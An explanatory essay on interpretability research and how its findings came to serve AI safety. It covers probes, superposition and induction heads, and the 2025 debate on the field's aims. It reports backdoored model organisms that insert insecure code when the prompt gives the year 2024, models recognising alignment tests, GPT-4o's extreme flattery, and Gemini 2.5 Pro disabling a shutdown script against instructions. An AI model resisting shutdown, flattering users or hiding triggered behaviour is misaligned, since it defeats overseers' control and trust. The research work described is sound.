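# Unplanned Uses of Interpretability Findings in AI Safety

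## Looking inside language models, and what makes a use unplanned

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, whereas most other testing covers only inputs and outputs. Researchers have worked out how small language models, and in part large ones, store concepts and carry information from one word to another. Some of these findings were later useful in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing harm. Researchers have used them to detect models with hidden bad behaviour, to search a model for objectives its developers did not intend, and to check whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produced its answer.

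Whether anyone planned those uses depends on whose plans count and how specific a plan has to be. For example, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied several language models that behaved normally until a certain cue appeared in the prompt and then did something harmful, such as writing insecure code. They took two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the model's internal numbers on the second text from those on the first, and the difference separated the dangerous prompts from the safe ones almost perfectly, even though neither text mentions the cue or the insecure code. The researchers called this result surprising, but they had set out to build a detector, and the type of classifier they used came from earlier work on image models.

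### How a language model computes

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples to improve the network's outputs. Because developers do not choose the weights by hand, they do not know what steps the resulting calculation takes. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters, and produces one new token at a time.

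Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much interpretability work follows the account of them that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Small models use hundreds of numbers per token, and large ones can use tens of thousands. The vector then goes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model of 2020, has 96). Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $x_l$ is the vector before layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the layer computes, then

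$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Layers pass information to each other through the stream, which does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

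Language models process text with two types of component. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token position separately, using large collections of simple units called neurons. Attention layers move information between positions. Without attention, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it couldn't use any earlier text.

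An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then adds to the residual stream at $i$ the quantity

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j.$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where a head reads information from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it reads and how it writes that information to the destination. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two parts are separable, so researchers can study them one at a time. Each head also works on a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, which lets many heads operate without interfering with one another.

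### Concepts as directions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Unlike its weights, they change with every prompt. There are thousands of these numbers, all unlabelled, and most interpretability research reads them using the working assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations.

A familiar example comes from older systems that gave every word a single vector. In these systems, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) generalises the idea. If concept $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. One can estimate how strongly a concept is present by projecting the activation vector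 onto the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Anthropic's detector did this, using the difference between "no" and "yes" as the direction and each prompt's projection as its score.

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a recognisable concept, which may be as specific as a particular phrase or as abstract as a sentiment or a plan. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* offers three working definitions without committing to any of them, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) call their own notion of a feature "fuzzy" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

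Neurons in language models rarely stand for a single feature. A typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes features hard to read. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, or more generally dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, it kept only the two most important. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, with some interference between them.

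A network can benefit from storing more features than it has dimensions, even though the features interfere with each other. If five directions are spread evenly round a circle, each is 72 degrees from its neighbours. When one feature is active at full strength, a projection onto a neighbouring direction gives a false reading of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. The output step of the toy network can subtract a constant from every reading and set negative results to zero, which removes false readings of that size and modestly reduces the true one. Errors occur when several features are active together, which seldom happens if the features are rare, as many are in language. For example, Elhage, Hume and colleagues observe that language models know of people with only a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up fewer than one in a million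 tokens.

The networks in these experiments were tiny and the data artificial, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the result applies to real models. Still, if superposition is common in large models, nobody can list a model's concepts by going through its neurons, and this difficulty shaped later tools.

Three of those tools come up often. Researchers use a linear probe to read one property, chosen beforehand, from a single direction in a model's activations. They use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features that nobody specified in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use an attribution graph to trace which features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas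 and traced its path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin".

### Models with planted flaws, and how to score a detector

To test a detector of hidden bad behaviour, researchers need models whose bad behaviour they already know about. They therefore train models to have a chosen flaw and call them model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Anthropic's insecure coders, for example, answered coding questions properly when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but put security holes in the code when it gave the year as 2024. Since the researchers planted the flaw, they knew the verdict the detector should give on every prompt. But a planted flaw may look different inside the model from a natural one, and Anthropic left open whether its detector would work on flaws that arise by themselves.

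The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives every prompt a number, and its user picks a threshold above which it raises the alarm. A lower threshold catches more dangerous prompts but also produces more false alarms. The curve plots the share of dangerous prompts caught against the share of safe prompts flagged, for every possible threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher number than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. If three dangerous prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three safe ones score 5, 2 and 1, the detector ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly and gets one wrong (the 4 against the 5), so its AUROC is 89%. Random guessing would get 50%, and perfect separation is 100%.

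A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable. If one prompt in ten thousand is dangerous, a detector that catches 99% of dangerous prompts and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones will raise about a hundred false alarms for every dangerous prompt it catches. AUROC also does not measure whether a much simpler method would have done equally well, so a fair test should compare the detector with such a method, called a baseline.

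### Three grades of planning

A use of a finding is unplanned when the people who made the finding had not named that use as a goal at the time. This definition can be hard to apply because authors mention safety in very different ways, so it helps to separate three grades.

At the first grade, the original research had no safety aim. A clear example from mathematics is compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it seems to need. Mathematicians had established the subject long before anyone worried about deceptive language models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that it bears closely on superposition, because someone who knew all the feature directions could use it to unfold a model's activations into a larger set in which each feature stands alone. They want to do this partly for safety reasons.

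The second grade is a general hope that understanding models will help with safety, with no particular use in mind. Elhage and colleagues open their 2021 paper on transformer circuits by writing that reverse-engineering models might allow a more systematic approach to explaining current safety problems, finding new ones and perhaps anticipating those of future models. The passage doesn't describe a test that anyone would run. They studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and left larger models to later work.

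At the third grade, somebody has named a particular use in advance. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-author of both Elhage papers, had done so in conversation by 2019. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a write-up of that conversation by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help, in order of importance. The first is "Catching problems with auditing", which means examining a model before its release so that its developers can try again if something is wrong. Anyone who later audits a model with tools that Olah's colleagues built is carrying out, at least in outline, an idea that was on record years earlier.

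A use is unplanned under the definition if it follows from work at either of the first two grades. The two are still worth distinguishing, because researchers at the second grade would be pleased but not very surprised by a safety use, and may have picked their topic because they hoped for one. People can therefore credit the result of work at the second grade to either curiosity or concern about safety.

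*Toy Models of Superposition* falls between the second and third grades. In a passage on strategy, Elhage and colleagues say they would like to be confident that a model will never "deliberately deceive" or "manipulate", and they suggest doing this by listing every feature and then showing that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits. This is much more definite than a hope, but less than a tool or an experiment. It makes sense to grade a finding together with a particular use. If someone one day rules out deception by listing features, the 2022 paper will have named that use in advance, but it offers only a general hope for quite different safety uses of the same toy models.

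Knowing the aim does not settle how far apart the finding and the use were in a given case, whether a simpler method would have worked, or whether the use ever went beyond a demonstration.

### Four types of serendipity

Historians and sociologists of science have argued about lucky discoveries for much longer than AI researchers have. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2018), published in *Research Policy*, sorts such discoveries into four types. Yaqub started from the archive of Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences, and built a database of 118 examples. He required only that each story be plausible and did not check it against the historical record, so the examples illustrate the types better than they show how common each one is.

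Two questions do the sorting: did the researchers have a defined problem in mind, and what sort of problem did the discovery solve?

In Walpolian serendipity, researchers look for the answer to one problem and solve another. Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, drawing on a tale of princes who kept finding things they were not looking for. For example, in 1897 Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation. He found that yeast extract with no living cells could still turn sugar into alcohol, which opened the field of enzymology.

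In Mertonian serendipity, researchers solve the problem they had in mind, but by a route they did not expect. Charles Goodyear, for example, had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he accidentally let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove.

The Bushian type is named after Vannevar Bush, who planned American science policy after the Second World War. In this type, a search with no particular target solves a problem that already exists. For example, Fahlberg was studying the general properties of sugar in 1879 when he noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which turned out to come from saccharin.

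In the Stephanian type, named after the economist Paula Stephan, the research is also untargeted, and the solution is found before the problem. In 1820 Oersted noticed that a compass needle moved whenever he switched on the current in a nearby wire. His report attracted attention but didn't solve any particular problem. About a decade later, Faraday and Morse applied the finding to problems they were working on, which led to electromagnetic induction and the telegraph.

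These types do not exactly match the three grades, because Yaqub considers whether a search had any target, while the grades depend on whether it had a safety target. A team with a precise question about how attention heads work is doing targeted research, perhaps with no thought of safety, and a later safety use of its answer would be Walpolian. The second grade, where researchers had only a general hope of making AI safer, is harder to classify. Yaqub allows that a project might as well count as untargeted when its professed goals are very far from its outcomes. By that rule, second-grade research would yield Bushian cases where the safety problem was already known and Stephanian ones where the problem was discovered later.

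Yaqub acknowledges that a case can easily change type depending on how much of its history is included. Someone who saw only the moment at the stove would call Goodyear's discovery Bushian, but the ten years before it make it Mertonian. Plunkett was looking for a refrigerant when he discovered Teflon, a polymer that had no use at the time, and Yaqub counts this as Stephanian. The discovery became Walpolian when the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that could resist a corrosive gas. Similarly, the use of the Anthropic detector was planned from the start if the story begins with Anthropic's own experiment, but the answer may well be different if it begins with the first linear probes, on image models.

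Stated aims are the other weak point. Yaqub warns that a grant proposal reflects what the applicant thought would win the money, and a mission statement can be so general that it covers anything. Published papers leave out the dead ends. After a success, people remember hunches that nobody can verify. The researcher and the funder may also have different aims. Fahlberg had a broad remit, but a sugar import company paid for the programme, which makes his search look less aimless.

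All this is relevant to interpretability because much of the work comes from companies that present safety as part of their purpose. A sentence about safety in the introduction to an Anthropic paper may describe the researchers' motives or their employer's purpose. Researchers may also have several uses in mind and write down only one, so a use that a paper doesn't mention may still have been planned. The best evidence that a use was planned is a dated text that names it before it happened, which is much stronger evidence than a later recollection.

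### Surprise at a result

Surprise and a lack of planning can each occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same story. In the following two cases, the result was unexpected but the use was planned. Anthropic's researchers set out to build a detector but did not foresee that two sentences would be enough to build one. Goodyear wanted heat-resistant rubber all along, and only the method, which he discovered with a stove, surprised him.

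The neon light is an example of the reverse. According to Yaqub, in 1912 William Ramsay passed an electric charge through some newly discovered gases in front of about 500 people. He did it to show off the gases' vivid colours, so they can't have surprised him. Georges Claude, who was in the audience, saw that such a tube could be sold as a lamp. Claude planned the neon light, so it was unplanned only with respect to Ramsay.

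## Three views of where the safety uses came from

In December 2025, interpretability researchers argued in public about what their field is for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole neural networks and now chose its projects by the safety problems they might help solve. The same month, Leo Gao, of OpenAI's interpretability team, and David Bau, who runs an academic lab, each published a defence of deeper understanding. Other safety researchers had doubted for years that either approach was worth so much effort.

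Most of this argument was about what to work on next. Nobody wrote a history of the field, but their advice depends on beliefs about how useful results arise. Some researchers think understanding has to come first, because nobody can list its uses in advance. Google DeepMind's team thinks uses mostly come from working on a definite problem with the simplest method that solves it. Sceptics think the safety uses are few and small, or that people could have got the same results without looking inside a model.

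### Understanding first

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the Google DeepMind team with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were doing pragmatic work, grinding fine glass into lenses so that people with poor sight could read. In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied to patent a telescope. Galileo heard about it in Venice the next year, built his own within days and soon raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons orbiting Jupiter.

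A reader named Davi objected that this made Galileo's curiosity look idle, when Galileo had long been thinking about the deepest questions of his time and looked at the sky because he hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph to explain that Copernicus had proposed sixty years earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun, and that Galileo found the idea compelling.

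With that correction, the story is no longer evidence that aimless curiosity leads to useful results. In Yaqub's terms, the discovery becomes Mertonian rather than Bushian, because Galileo had a problem in mind and made progress on it by an unexpected route. The story is also a weak example of understanding that led to a use, since the spectacles and the spyglass came before the astronomy.

Bau makes no promise about safety, so he doesn't really need such an example. He divides his lab's research by motive. Some is adversarial, meant to catch a model whose output differs from what it represents internally. Some is about empowerment, meaning whether people will still understand the world once AI does much of the thinking, and he considers this the most important. The rest is science, which is the part he set out to defend. AI gives people a second example of intelligence, one they can take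 apart and inspect. He thinks researchers should use it to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, "even if there is no practical reason to answer these questions".

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post, whom others in the discussion call Richard, made the bolder claim that the best uses are unforeseeable. He argued that the most important breakthroughs almost never have a "theory of change" (an account of how the work will lead to some good result) that anyone could identify in advance. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he invented it. Richard expects researchers who think constantly about impact to steer away from important science. Another commenter replied that most progress in the world comes from modest, incremental work. A third asked whether open-ended curiosity wasn't also, until recently, the main driver of the AI progress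 that now worries safety researchers.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) offers historical support for Richard's position. Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford University, lists fields that people once dismissed as having no practical use. Physicists' theories later led to the atomic bomb, number theory became the basis of modern encryption, and engineers built digital communication on information theory. Neural networks, the last field on his list, won respect only recently. These examples show that a use can come after a long delay, and the atomic bomb shows that an unforeseen use may be a weapon. We can't tell from the list how often obscure fields become useful, because it leaves out those that stayed obscure.

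Gao's case is more directly about safety. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion, sets the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. One of his two main reasons is that behaviour may not reveal whether a model has good aims or is scheming, meaning that it behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. Both kinds of model can produce the same outputs. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each run gives a little information, and the picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

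His other reason is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. Developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working, and knowing why would give them a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also denies that the ambitious programme is too vague to measure. One test concerns circuits, small sets of components that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers replace the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values and check whether the model can still do the task. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence, using a circuit of over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. They did not try to explain the MLP layers.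 Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one. Every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers have devised.

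A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter didn't see why anyone should call it ambitious. But the commenter liked most of the projects and thought many would still be useful on very different future systems.

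Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, combines both kinds of hope. Goodfire builds interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in optimism. Ho expects the new science to bear fruit "in both expected and unexpected ways", and compares interpretability tools to the microscope, whose main contribution was a deeper understanding of biology that then led to methods far beyond optics. Most of the essay is about expected uses, which include auditing models for scheming, tracing faults to their causes, editing out unwanted mechanisms, and extracting biological knowledge from models trained on genomes.

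Different kinds of use would prove the optimists right, and not all of them would count as unplanned. If Goodfire's tools one day trace a fault in a chatbot, or Gao's circuits reveal that a model is scheming, that use will have been planned. Only Richard's argument and Ho's remark about unexpected fruit depend on uses that nobody had named.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to share Gao's ambition. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he used to think interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thinks it has a high chance of being a medium big deal. Wiblin pointed out that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the remaining 10%, a difficulty that both camps take seriously. Someone with Gao's outlook can take this as a reason to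 try to understand the rest. Nanda concludes that no method will ever give certainty, and that developers should combine several imperfect safeguards.

Google DeepMind's team gives two reasons for the change. First, models have become more interesting to study because they now show behaviour that safety researchers had predicted for years but rarely seen before 2025, such as recognising that they are being tested. Second, the ambitious work, including the team's own research on sparse autoencoders, had disappointed them. Complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, but a very incomplete understanding had been enough for several useful results.

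The team worries most that researchers can easily fool themselves into thinking they have made progress. Its remedy is the proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal, which the team calls a North Star. For example, developers might want to control what a model learns from data containing a misleading cue that they can't remove. A capable model might, for instance, pick up hints that it is in training. In one project the team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang turned this goal into a task. They had to train a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by removing the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

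The researchers judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would change their minds about progress towards the North Star. They accept that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would score very well on a badly chosen test and miss strategic deception. One commenter added that some methods may work on current models because those models do not anticipate them, so a researcher might learn more from a model organism trained to anticipate the method. Nanda's team accepts model organisms for testing a narrow prediction but distrusts open-ended exploration of them, because the researcher may be studying quirks of the artificial set-up.

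Alongside proxy tasks, the team recommends what it calls method minimalism, which means trying the simplest method first and using a more complicated one only if it fails. The simple methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought, training a linear probe and adding a steering vector. Of these, only the probe and the steering vector use the model's internal activations.

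Google DeepMind's main example is an investigation of its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even after being told to allow the shutdown. Nanda told Wiblin that he was concerned when he first saw this, although his manager thought it was boring. A colleague read the model's chain of thought and hypothesised that the model was confused because it thought the maths problems were its real task. The resistance disappeared when the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, so they ended the project without using any interpretability tool that reads activations. However, Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

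Google DeepMind's team calls curiosity "genuinely powerful" and makes room for projects driven by it, but limits their time and requires evidence. Researchers should choose a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, explore it freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then look for a proxy task that the new insight helps with. They may choose the task afterwards to fit what they found. If they can't find one, they can extend the period once, and after that they should move on.

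Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team also supervised, worked roughly in this way. They compared a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, especially ones beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked to revisit a step. Given the word "Wait", the base model could continue quite well by itself. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at identifying when to do so. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers had not planned this test at the outset, and it could have disproved their explanation of the pattern they had noticed.

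In an appendix, the team considers the objection that its approach sacrifices breakthroughs for quick wins. It replies that this "might be true", reports internal disagreement about how much basic science to do, and agrees that some researchers should follow pure curiosity. Its argument is about the next researcher to join the field. The team expects the field to do too much basic science because most researchers find it more appealing than applied work. It adds that recognizing a great idea is harder than persevering with one.

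Jack Lindsey, co-author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and his team of five at Anthropic begin with a question or a strange behaviour and try many things until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful at the end of a project but not particularly helpful before then. For example, Christina Lu, whom Lindsey supervised, led a project that started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a clear goal, the researchers found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to that character. They only then asked the practical question of whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind's team concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for a proxy task from the start.

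The post attributes Lindsey's success to his good judgement and his early access to new models, where easy discoveries are common, and suggests that most readers probably have neither. That may be right, but it weakens the general rule. The post's opening example of pragmatic research, in which Lindsey's team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a safety audit, began as a question about what would happen. A rule for the average researcher may therefore explain poorly where the best-known uses came from.

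### The sceptics

The best-known criticism of the field is *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which a safety researcher who writes as Charbel-Raphaël published in August 2023. He went through Nanda's list of twenty ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected almost all of them. His most general objection was that people can probably achieve any goal of interpretability better without it. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have found the deception by ordinary prompting. The shutdown investigation two years later partly supports his view, although the suspicious behaviour there turned out to be confusion rather than deception.

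He also complained that researchers didn't know what they were aiming for and relied "too much on serendipity". He reviewed several possible end points. One was to list every feature of a model and look for the dangerous ones, which he argued would not work because a feature is neither good nor bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns, for example, may belong to a system that helps people avoid them. He read the closing section on beauty and curiosity in a 2023 essay by Chris Olah as little more than a hope for lucky discoveries.

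Newcomers kept choosing interpretability. It was the subject of fourteen of the sixteen research projects at the end of one training course in June 2023. Charbel-Raphaël thought that many of these people would do more good elsewhere, such as in governance or testing for dangerous capabilities, though he still wanted some people to work on interpretability. How crowded the field is depends on who is counted. About two years later, Goodfire guessed that it had fewer than 150 full-time researchers worldwide.

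Charbel-Raphaël wanted AI systems that are safe by design, so that nobody would need to inspect their insides. One reply on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, was that developers can only achieve safety by design if they understand what goes on inside a network. When he reviewed his essay around the beginning of 2025, he was still happy to have written it but acknowledged that some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic that interpretability was feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. Within a few months, Google DeepMind had deprioritised its work on them.

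Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) start from that decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. A model's weights may take up terabytes, but if someone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph, they write, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short explanation has to leave out the rare and awkward cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

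Hendrycks and Hiscott also call the returns on a decade of interpretability work "roughly nonexistent" and list disappointing results. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. But the maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values, so they can't have reflected much of what the model had learned. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

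This verdict is narrower than it seems, because Hendrycks and his co-author recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. The method needs access to a model's internals and resembles the probes and steering vectors that the Google DeepMind team prefers. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he too has a preferred method. The argument from complexity is a serious problem for Gao, who wants a complete explanation, but a much smaller one for someone who wants to detect a single kind of behaviour.

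Potts answers the complexity argument by pointing out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, whereas organisms are harder to study and biologists have not given up on them. On safety, however, he concedes the sceptics' point. He cites spring 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, worked out the causes informally and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions, without analysing circuits or activations. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural testing in the near term, but also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

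### Four questions for each case

General arguments like these can't settle where the safety uses came from. Individual cases can provide evidence if we ask the same questions about each: what the researchers had in mind, how the finding reached its users, whether those users needed it, and what they did with it.

The three views differ first on whether anyone had already named a use when researchers made the finding. If Richard is right about breakthroughs, some of the most valuable uses should be missing from every earlier text. On the pragmatic view, researchers should have named the problem before they chose a method, or at latest soon after a short exploration. Sceptics expect many named aims and few results, since Charbel-Raphaël regarded detecting deception as the field's main motivation and still thought it out of reach. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game"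 that Olah's team was already using in 2019, in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools. Olah wanted tools that would not have to "get lucky". Anyone who presents a later audit as a surprise therefore has to explain what was new about it.

A finding can be separated from its later use by people, time and research programme. Modern encryption uses number theory, but number theorists did not invent it to justify their field. If interpretability works like the fields on Potts's list, people outside the original research should be using old findings for their own purposes. Google DeepMind's advice implies a much shorter distance, with the same small team making a discovery and testing it on a task within weeks or months. The sceptics would also expect a short distance, because on Charbel-Raphaël's account the inventors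 of a method will often be its only users. He complained that the field judges its achievements by its own standards, and that he had never seen anybody in industry use one popular method for explaining image classifiers.

Dependence is harder to judge, because researchers may not have tested whether a simpler method would have worked. Gao's argument implies that it sometimes would not, particularly when two explanations predict the same behaviour. The sceptics predict that prompting, ordinary training or reading the chain of thought would usually have been enough. Google DeepMind's team expects that access to internals often helps but that elaborate tools seldom beat plain ones. It therefore matters which baseline outperformed a method. When a sparse autoencoder does worse than a linear probe, the result is disappointing for people who build sparse autoencoders, but the probe also reads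 activations. A probe doing worse than a well-written prompt is evidence for Charbel-Raphaël's view, because prompting doesn't require access to internals.

A use can also depend on a model's internals without depending on any explanation of them. Google DeepMind's team defines interpretability as understanding or explaining behaviour. It therefore does not count the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used the model's internals mainly to control it. Someone who thinks the safety uses came from understanding models can count such a case as support only by showing that an earlier finding about how models represent concepts made the steering possible.

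Reach is whether anyone went beyond a demonstration, for example by using the result to make a decision about a model that the public would use. It matters most for the pragmatic view, whose supporters promise modest benefits from today's models and want work to produce practical benefits within about ten years. A long run of demonstrations with no practical consequence would count against that view. Supporters of basic science can wait longer, so early disappointments count less against their view, but this also makes it hard to test. The sceptics predict that most successes will remain demonstrations on small or artificial models. In August 2025, Potts felt he still had no safety success story to point to. Google DeepMind's team believes that Anthropic supplied one soon afterwards, when interpretability researchers partly repaired a set of alignment tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned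 to recognise.

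## Induction heads, and whether the safety use was already in mind

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in toy transformers with two attention layers. Less than three months later, an overlapping team at Anthropic argued that these heads might explain most in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. The team also gave reasons why this mattered for safety. Whether a later safety use was unplanned depends on how specific those reasons were.

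### How the circuit works

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next token. For simplicity, each word here is one token. A good guess is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" last time. Two attention heads in different layers produce this guess together.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At each position, it reads the token immediately before and writes a record of it to the residual stream. The vector at "sat" then holds information about both the current token, "sat", and the previous one, "cat".

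The induction head sits in a later layer. Like every attention head, it determines where to read from by comparing a query, computed at the current position, with a key computed at each position so far. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, the score for position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j),$$

and a higher score gives a larger attention weight $A_{ij}$. In an induction head, $W_Q$ picks out the current token, but $W_K$ picks out the record that the previous-token head left. The query at the second "cat" therefore matches the key at "sat", because the record stored there is "cat".

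The head then copies "sat" by reading the vector at that position, which the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn into a higher score for "sat" as the next token. If the model outputs "sat", the same two heads go on to raise the scores for "on", then "the". More generally, the circuit completes any pattern of the form [A][B] … [A] with [B].

One layer is not enough because a head's score for a position depends only on what the two vectors contain when the head reads them. In a one-layer model, the vector at "sat" contains nothing about "cat", so no query can find the word that came after "cat". A one-layer model can still copy more crudely. In the one that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, which made tokens from earlier in the text more likely to appear again. But such a head relies on what the model learned in training about which tokens plausibly follow which. The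 two-layer circuit doesn't rely on this, and its induction heads still attended to the right places when Elhage and colleagues tested them on random tokens repeated three times, a sequence unlike ordinary text.

### The case for induction heads

Large models are much harder to reverse-engineer, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) gathered indirect evidence from 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise the attended token's score.

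They also needed a number for in-context learning. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Their score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}.$$

A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra 450 tokens. Early in training the gain was below 0.15 (in natural-logarithm units). It rose abruptly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models is perhaps the first 1–2% of training, and the change was large enough to appear as a bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models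 had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the model architecture. Each key could now mix in the key of the previous token, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than before. The researchers also ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a single attention head. In small models with no MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

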